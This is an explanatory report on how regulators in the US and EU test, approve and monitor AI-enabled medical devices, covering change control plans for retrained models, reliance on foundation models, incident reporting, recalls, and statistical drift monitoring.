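A fixed test also leaves the same gaps in every company's evidence. If it contained no X-rays from portable machines, no company would have to check how its tool performs on them, and the same weakness could reach every hospital. The test would need regular updates as equipment and guidelines change, which would make scores from different years harder to compare.

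Who writes the test matters too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards in close collaboration with industry and standards bodies rather than alone. Companies know where their products fail, so a regulator should ask them. But they shouldn't choose the cases or set the pass marks for a test their own products have to pass.

These risks seem manageable if an independent body holds the cases, limits each company to one or two attempts per product, records every attempt for the regulator and replaces some of the cases each year. It should report a pass or fail for each dangerous finding, with no overall score that a company could advertise. It should also test the finished tool, so that a developer can't use its base model's result to sell every product built on that model.

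Even then, a pass should only be a minimum requirement. A regulator could reject a tool that misses collapsed lungs on the shared test, however well it did in the manufacturer's own study. A tool that passes would still need a reader study with its intended users, because a test on 1,000 hidden X-rays can't show whether a tired radiologist will correct a bad draft. Reviewers should give very little weight to a public score like the imagined company's 92%, which is useful earlier, when a manufacturer is choosing a model to build on.

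## What happens when the model changes after approval?

A test before approval measures one version of a tool, but manufacturers often retrain their models on new data afterwards. Retraining can adjust all of a model's internal numbers at once, so the model may give different answers on images where the developer intended no change. By contrast, if a manufacturer changes a screw in an implant, the rest of the implant stays the same, and engineers can measure the new screw's strength on a bench.

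Suppose an update raises a detector's sensitivity from 90% to 92%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the new version might catch 20 whom the old version missed, and still catch everyone the old version caught. The same increase could also come from catching 70 whom the old version missed and missing 50 whom the old version had caught.

This happened on a small scale with Fibresolve, software that analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Some of the team work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

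| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients with other lung diseases, correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. Judging by the published confidence intervals, one of the new errors was a patient who had the disease and whom version 2 missed. The update is better for the group as a whole, but regulators have to decide how many new errors an update may introduce.

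### The predetermined change control plan

In the US, a manufacturer generally has to file a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The median wait for a decision was 142 days in 2025, so a company that retrained its model every three months would typically have the next version ready before it received a decision on the previous one.

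A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this wait. The manufacturer lists its intended changes in the original submission, the FDA reviews them along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without asking again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Both versions ask for the same three parts, which the December text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), explains in detail:

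- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
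- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias between patient groups, and the combined effect of all of them.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing only with the most recent version would let small losses add up. If each update were allowed to lose two percentage points, five updates could each pass and lose ten points in total.

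If a new version fails its test for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The FDA also asks how users will learn about changes and whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the manufacturer can't lawfully sell it. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate has to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the manufacturer later changed under the plan.

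### A detector on a new X-ray machine

One of the FDA's fictional examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's list. The manufacturer has tested it only on certain X-ray machines. The manufacturer's plan covers retraining the software to find more misplaced tubes and extending it to other machines.

The manufacturer collects new images, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. Sensitivity improves by the planned amount, and performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. The manufacturer can then change the label and release the update without a new submission.

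The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to detect collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan didn't mention collapsed lungs. The FDA has reviewed neither the new task nor the test for it. Other examples in the guidance draw the line in similar places:

| Software | Inside the plan | Needs a new submission |
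|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube detector | Working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |
| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | A version for patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

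The FDA gives no figures for the feeding-tube detector, but hypothetical ones show what the protocol has to control. Suppose the original software finds 90% of misplaced tubes in X-rays from the old machines and 78% in those from a new one. After retraining, it finds 88% and 90% respectively. If 80% of patients have their X-rays on the old machines, overall sensitivity rises from 87.6% to 88.4%, even though the software has become slightly worse for those patients.

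Whether the manufacturer can release this version depends on how large a loss the protocol allows. A strict limit is expensive to test. If two versions are equally sensitive, the number of diseased patients needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of *m* is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, d}{m^2}$$

where *d* is the share of those patients on whom the versions disagree. If they disagree on 6%, about the rate for Fibresolve, the manufacturer needs about 190 patients to rule out a five-point loss and about 4,700 to rule out a one-point loss.

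Fibresolve's plan set the limit at ten percentage points. That is generous for a tool that detects only 41% of cases, since a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it now finds. Version 2 would have passed even a two-point limit, but the plan could also have allowed a worse update.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also reused the 300 patients from the test of version 1. This makes the comparison between versions more precise, but a company that reuses patients for every update can gradually fit its model to them. The records are also old, dating from 2005 to 2018. Later updates should also be tested on some new patients, especially since the FDA approves the test in advance and doesn't review the results before the update reaches hospitals.

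### How many devices have a plan?

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The share is probably rising. Carvalho (2025) counted 15 AI-enabled devices with a plan by the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the FDA authorised about 28 more in 2025, roughly 8% of that year's 335 authorisations. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with a plan by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025.

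Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect that unidentified barriers contribute to it. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before it has sold anything. Some companies may also be content to sell a model that never changes.

Hospitals can learn the outline of most plans from public documents. For 72% of the plans, these covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be notified. But of the plans that described notification, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, and only 30% included direct correspondence. A radiologist who read the manual when the hospital bought the software could easily miss a later change to the manual. According to the radiology preprint, no public summary stated how far performance would have to fall before the manufacturer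 retrained the model.

### Planned changes in Europe

Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A manufacturer can therefore describe its planned retraining in the technical file, have the notified body assess the plan with the device, and later carry it out without a new assessment.

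The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, as Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. One notified body might accept "retraining on new images every three months", while another might want pass marks for each type of scanner. The FDA's guidance would be a sensible template until Europe has its own.

Device law has no direct equivalent of this exception. Khan and Saeed note that the MDCG's 2020 guidance on significant changes covers only devices that still rely on certificates from before the MDR. For other devices, manufacturers manage changes through their quality systems, under the notified body's supervision. If the notified body has certified a device's technical file individually, the manufacturer generally needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. A retrained detector could therefore stay within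 its plan under the AI Act and still need approval under the MDR. The manufacturer should ask the notified body to review the plan under both laws at once.

For now, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical file. This is cautious, but it would cover most worthwhile updates, since manufacturers usually retrain a model to improve its performance. Without a clear way to plan for such changes, a company might choose not to update an ageing model.

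Devices sold before August 2028 are exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, but a significant design change would end that exemption. These devices will also have had no initial assessment under the Act in which the manufacturer could have planned updates.

### When another company owns the model

The company behind the imagined X-ray reporting tool has less control, because the tool runs on another developer's foundation model. That developer may update the model for all its customers, most of whom work outside medicine. Suppose the tool shows a red banner whenever a draft begins with the word "urgent", and the updated model puts that word at the end instead. The radiologist would no longer see the banner, even if the new model were better at reading X-rays.

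A change control plan is a poor fit here because the manufacturer can't describe an update that another company hasn't built yet. In November 2025, an FDA official asked in a set of slides how specific a plan for a generative device can be and what limits it should put on automatic updates (Guerrieri, 2025, *FDA Perspective*). According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is still considering a range of approaches in its August 2026 discussion paper, from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before each change.

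A plan could instead describe the test and let the manufacturer install any version that passes. This might work for a product like UpDoc's, where the language model doesn't determine the medical result. It is riskier for products that write free-form reports, because a new model may make a kind of mistake that the test wasn't designed to detect.

The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the manufacturer's software always calls one fixed version of the model. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate now for pinning and advance notice of changes. But pinning only works while the developer keeps the old version running, and developers have already discontinued many of the models tested in clinical trials. A manufacturer could avoid this dependence by using an open-weight model, though it would then have to host and secure the model itself.

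Contracts can cover some of the remaining risk. Hall Render suggests terms on model versions, notice of updates, audit rights and what happens after an incident. In Europe, a company that gives a general model a medical purpose takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk AI system. The model's developer is supposed to give the company the information it needs, but Khan and Saeed warn that the company may have no way to force a developer outside the EU to do so. They recommend making this documentation a condition of the purchase. A small device company may struggle to get such terms from a large AI developer.

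Khan and Saeed also work through a case in which a developer retrains the model behind a symptom-checking tool, and the tool starts ranking patients differently. The tool's manufacturer retests it, including on separate patient groups, informs its notified body and returns to the last validated version in the meantime. The manufacturer can't go back if the developer has already switched the old version off, so their contract should require an overlap between versions.

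The manufacturer also needs a way to notice changes that nobody announced. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running the same test every night would be enough. Such a test is much better at detecting a change in the model than at showing that the model is still safe. If an update changes the findings on 2% of X-rays, a nightly test on 300 X-rays has a 99.8% chance of including at least one affected X-ray ($1 - 0.98^{300}$), though the manufacturer would still have to distinguish the change from the model's ordinary variation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dangerous errors from 1% to 2%, however, the manufacturer would need at least about 800 X-rays, and more if the old and new versions often disagree.

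A nightly alarm should therefore lead to a full new test. The FDA is considering using the tests from before approval as a baseline, which the manufacturer would repeat after a change. This could take a lot of radiologists' time. If they need 150 hours to grade about 3,000 draft reports, repeating the grading for four model updates a year would take 600 hours.

### A confidential file on the foundation model

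Even a careful manufacturer may not know what data went into the model or how it tends to fail. The FDA's device master file programme already lets a supplier send confidential information directly to the agency. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares it to the arrangement for drug capsules, where the capsule maker can tell the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

In the discussion paper, the FDA suggests voluntary files of this kind for foundation models. According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on medical benchmarks and for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. A device manufacturer could refer to the file in its submission with the developer's permission. If ten companies built devices on one model, the developer would have to explain the model only once. The file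 would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective.

One objection is that developers have little reason to take part. The FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics) and asks what would make the files useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, and a file could alert regulators to weaknesses they would otherwise miss.

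The file would be confidential, so competitors would not see it, which answers part of this objection. Innolitics adds that device makers may prefer a model whose developer has already helped with the FDA's questions. That is plausible if several models are about equally good, but if one is clearly better, device makers will probably use it with or without a file. Developers that sell in the EU have already done some of the work, because they have to document their models for the businesses that build on them.

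The FDA could strengthen the incentive by asking for more testing when a model has no file. That would be fair, because the agency would know less about how the model might fail. The device maker would then have a reason to press the developer for a file or choose another developer.

A manufacturer would still not learn from a master file that the model is about to change, because the information goes to the FDA. An attorney interviewed by MedTech Dive expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report updates, but a device maker can't report an update it doesn't know about. Before approving a tool whose errors can kill, the FDA should therefore require a pinned version and a guaranteed notice period, whether or not the developer has filed anything. A manufacturer that can't get those terms should build on a different model.

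## How are devices watched once they are in use?

A device whose model never changes can still become less accurate, because a hospital may buy new scanners, process its images differently or start treating other kinds of patients. In the British breast-screening case, an upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women the software recalled. US and EU law both rely mainly on manufacturers to notice such problems, but EU law requires them to look more actively.

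### What manufacturers have to report

US rules require a manufacturer to tell the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

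In the EU, every manufacturer needs a surveillance plan for collecting and analysing data on its device. It must also write periodic safety reports, at least once a year for class IIb and III devices and every two years for class IIa. If it corrects or withdraws a device for safety reasons, it has to send users a field safety notice.

| Event | Manufacturer's deadline in the US | Manufacturer's deadline in the EU |
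|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if it requires action to prevent substantial harm | 2 days |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if unanticipated |
| Malfunction that could have caused serious harm | 30 days | 15 days |

European manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This requirement suits software better than reports of single incidents do, but it works only if someone notices the incidents.

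Article 72 of the AI Act will require more from August 2028, unless the reform before the European Parliament removes it. Manufacturers will have to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life, and check that the device still complies with the Act. They can build this into their existing surveillance plan. Hospitals will have to monitor the device as its instructions describe, tell the manufacturer about risks and keep the device's automatic logs for at least six months. US law has no general duty to measure a cleared device's accuracy in use, though the FDA can impose one on particular devices.

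### Why a pump is easier to report than an algorithm

A decline in an AI detector's performance can be harder to notice than a mechanical failure. When an infusion pump stops delivering a drug, a nurse can see that it has stopped, and an engineer can take it apart to look for the fault. If a detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital with ten diseased patients a month, it misses two patients a month instead of one. The manufacturer never claimed the device would find every case, so neither miss looks like a malfunction. If a radiologist catches both, nobody is hurt and there may be nothing to report.

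*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be sound, since one in five patients given that prediction should be healthy. But if the software gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk, and a report about any one of those patients would not reveal this.

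Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. They have little reason to report that, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never hear about it.

### What the American reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 reports (63%). They also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their table, in which the four most-reported product types account for 82%.

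These numbers can't be used to rank products, because the database doesn't record how often anyone used each device. A manufacturer with many reports may just report problems more diligently. Many of the glucose monitor's malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

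The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the data involved the glucose monitor, but neither report contained any sign that the device was to blame. One "injury" followed a false negative from software that analyses the heart's arteries, and the manufacturer traced this to an analyst's mistake.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Without these details, an investigator can't tell whether errors began after a hospital changed its scanner. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on known changes in their training data or in where and how hospitals use a device. These updates would help, but they wouldn't reveal changes the manufacturer doesn't know about.

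### What recalls show

A recall doesn't always take a device off the market. The manufacturer may correct it where it is, for example with a software update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

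The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too fast. The difference may also arise because large companies have more customers, who find more faults.

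The researchers also didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware. A CT scanner with an AI feature has many parts that can fail, and its maker may have had no reason to run a clinical study of the AI. In a later study by Ren and Caiani, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. After the study adjusted for hardware and other factors, missing information about clinical studies was associated with only a 39% higher estimated risk of recall, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher. A link between weak evidence and recalls is therefore plausible but far from established.

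Ren and Caiani also searched MAUDE and the safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report in either source for 826 of 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. They searched by company and product name, so they probably missed some reports. Even so, a hospital shouldn't take a lack of reports as evidence that a device works well.

### Watching inputs and outputs

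Drift is a change in a device's inputs or performance after the device goes into use. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the mix of patients or images changes. In concept drift, the same inputs come to indicate something different. For example, if a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier, a prescription may become a weaker sign of severe infection.

The quickest check is to compare current inputs with those from an earlier period. One common measure is the population stability index:

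$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the expected share of inputs in each category and *a*ᵢ is the current share. If X-rays from portable machines rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the index is about 0.20. Analysts often investigate values above 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a large shift. They can calculate the index without waiting for diagnoses, but a high value may be a false alarm, since the software may read portable X-rays just as well as others. Concept drift may not affect the index at all.

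A hospital can also track how often the software flags a patient. The London mammography team noticed its badly set threshold this way after about two weeks. But the flag rate can barely change even when sensitivity falls seriously. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans a month, ten of which show a disease, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags about 58 or 59 scans. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it flags one fewer, which is impossible to notice when chance alone moves the monthly total by up to about 15 either way. If specificity falls to 90% instead, the total rises to about 108.

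### Checking against confirmed diagnoses

To measure sensitivity, the hospital has to find out which patients really had the disease. The number of confirmed cases it needs to detect a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives about 70 cases. The hospital would expect seven misses among them if performance had not changed, and would raise the alarm at 12 misses.

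| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Time at ten cases a month | Time at two cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | About 20 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 90% to 80% | About 70 | 7 months | Almost 3 years |
| 90% to 85% | About 250 | Just over 2 years | More than 10 years |

At the hospital with ten cases a month, the software would miss about seven extra patients before the test was complete. Checking the total every month could catch a large fall sooner but would cause more false alarms unless the hospital used a stricter limit.

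A better method is a CUSUM chart, a running score that the hospital updates after every confirmed case. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital adds 0.69 for each miss and subtracts 0.12 for each detection, never letting the score go below zero. The score tends to stay low at 90% sensitivity and climb at 80%. The hospital investigates when the score passes a limit chosen in advance, and a higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fall.

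Pooling data is much faster. Twenty hospitals with ten cases each would collect 70 cases in less than two weeks. Pooling works well if a fault affects every hospital. But if sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at only one of the twenty, the pooled figure falls only to 89.5%. The manufacturer therefore needs both pooled results and separate results for each hospital and type of machine.

All these calculations assume that someone finds the missed cases. If a hospital follows up only the patients the software flagged, measured sensitivity will be 100% however many cases the software misses. Radiologists' reports are a better check, but a radiologist who trusted the software may have missed the same cases. Hospitals could have a second radiologist read a random sample of images without seeing the software's output, or look for patients who come back later with the disease, though for breast cancer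 that can take years.

### Monitoring generative devices

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA describes similar checks for generative devices. A manufacturer could repeat its pre-approval benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift. According to Innolitics, the agency also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work.

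Re-benchmarking, which repeats a benchmark on the same cases, can show that an updated model has got worse but not that the hospital's patients have changed. Clinician review covers real patients but can easily miss rare errors. If 1% of an X-ray tool's draft reports contain a dangerous error and clinicians review 100 drafts a month, they have a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous errors in a given month. A supervisory agent could check every draft, but it would miss some errors, as LLM judges do.

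### Who monitors devices now?

Some monitoring programmes already exist. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares the output of imaging tools with radiologists' reports at participating sites. This is a practical way to pool data, but if radiologists have seen a tool's output, their agreement with it can overstate its accuracy. The FDA's TEMPO pilot also collects data from real use, but only for products from selected companies.

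The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, told the FDA that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools and how. Hospitals don't seem ready to take on the monitoring, since many have never assessed the accuracy of their AI.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its request, which set no policy, covered metrics, monitoring methods, data sources, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behaviour affects results. The agency was particularly interested in methods that hospitals and clinics already use at scale.

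It received more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reported. Device makers mostly opposed new requirements. AdvaMed argued that existing quality-system rules were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules require companies to collect feedback and handle complaints. But a hospital can't complain about misses it hasn't noticed, so complaints have the same weakness as incident reports.

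The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring. The British screening case is a good reason to reject this, since the upgrade there was to the mammography machines rather than the AI model.

Patients asked for more openness and broader measures of harm. The Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that people experience a device's errors as extra appointments, extra tests and distress. Incident reports rarely record these effects, although a false alarm rate would reflect some of them.

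### Who should pay?

In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association supports monitoring but wants manufacturers to be responsible for it. It argues that hospitals often can't see why a model fails, and that rural and other small hospitals may lack the staff for ongoing checks. Many of these hospitals have not adopted AI tools. The association warns that the cost could widen the gap between them and better-funded hospitals, and suggests training, technical help and possibly grants.

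The association also wants the FDA to match monitoring to a device's risk, from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance. Manufacturers would have to tell hospitals how a device is performing, and incident reports would have new fields for problems such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients. But it would exempt decision-support software that falls outside device law.

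The argument is a good one, even though hospitals have an interest in someone else paying. A manufacturer can write the monitoring software once for all its customers, while a small hospital with two cases a month would need almost three years to detect a large fall in sensitivity. Manufacturers may pass the cost on in their prices, as the association says they often do with FDA application fees, but that would still be cheaper than every hospital building its own system.

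The manufacturer can't monitor a device alone because the hospital holds the confirmed diagnoses. The purchase contract should therefore specify which results the hospital will share, how it will protect patients' privacy and who pays for the staff time. *Washington Download* (2025), from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), also supports sharing data between institutions. A regional registry could pool small hospitals' results, though each hospital would still need to track how often the device flags cases there to detect local problems.

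### Less proof before approval, more monitoring after it?

The FDA asks in the discussion paper whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring. According to Arnold & Porter, it also asks how manufacturers and others should divide the monitoring.

Innolitics, which builds AI medical devices for manufacturers and handles their regulatory filings, strongly supports requiring less testing before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before approval measures one version of a model on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. Monitoring, it says, covers the patients who use the device and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics expects that the FDA would end up with more evidence and that companies would spend less time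 and money getting to market. The American Hospital Association has proposed a milder version for AI devices, in which a company with a detailed monitoring plan could get several uses cleared with fewer applications.

The argument for monitoring is strongest for failures that no affordable study could find. If an error affects one patient in 10,000, a study of 3,000 would probably miss it, but it would occur every week in a widely used device. Monitoring also suits generative devices because people will ask them questions that no tester thought of.

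Incomplete reports in MAUDE cast doubt on Innolitics's assumption that "any serious manufacturer" will monitor its device anyway. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The device lobbies opposed new monitoring requirements in 2025. A company that gets easier approval in return for monitoring has less reason to look hard for problems once it is selling the product, because bad results could reduce sales.

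The FDA recently rejected a related proposal. In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to let manufacturers that already had a clearance sell some new radiology tools without a 510(k) review. In return, the manufacturers would accept extra conditions, which included a monitoring plan and user training, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argued that regulation was holding back AI in a country that could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

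The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency added that an earlier clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing such devices, as quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The petition would have removed the review, whereas the August paper only raises the possibility of accepting less certainty during review. If the FDA did so, it would still have to explain why monitoring that was too weak for conventional detectors in April is strong enough for generative devices, which are harder to test.

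Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed for this kind of trade in earlier guidance on higher-risk and novel devices, but has been reluctant to use it. Without new legal powers, the agency might also approve a device based on a promise it can't easily enforce.

The risk depends heavily on how many hospitals use a device at launch. Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 80% when its maker believes it is 90%, each hospital sees ten cases a month, and confirming a diagnosis takes three months. If 100 hospitals start at once, they take about two days to collect the 70 cases needed to detect the problem, but then have to wait for the diagnoses. By the time the diagnoses are confirmed, the device has missed about 300 more patients than its maker expected. If five hospitals start, collecting the cases takes about six weeks, but the device misses only about 22 extra patients before the problem is detected.

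The FDA should therefore accept uncertainty about a device at launch only if monitoring can resolve it quickly and the launch is limited. An X-ray drafting tool could reach its first few hospitals with little data on rare, non-urgent findings, as long as radiologists read every image. It should not reach any hospital without good evidence that it detects collapsed lungs, because missed cases could harm patients before monitoring revealed the problem.

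Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. This would address much of the fear that companies won't monitor their devices, since those that didn't would lose the right to sell them. The FDA would have to set the deadline, the required number of confirmed cases and the minimum performance before the first sale. If it can't legally make a clearance expire, it should ask for the full evidence before granting one.
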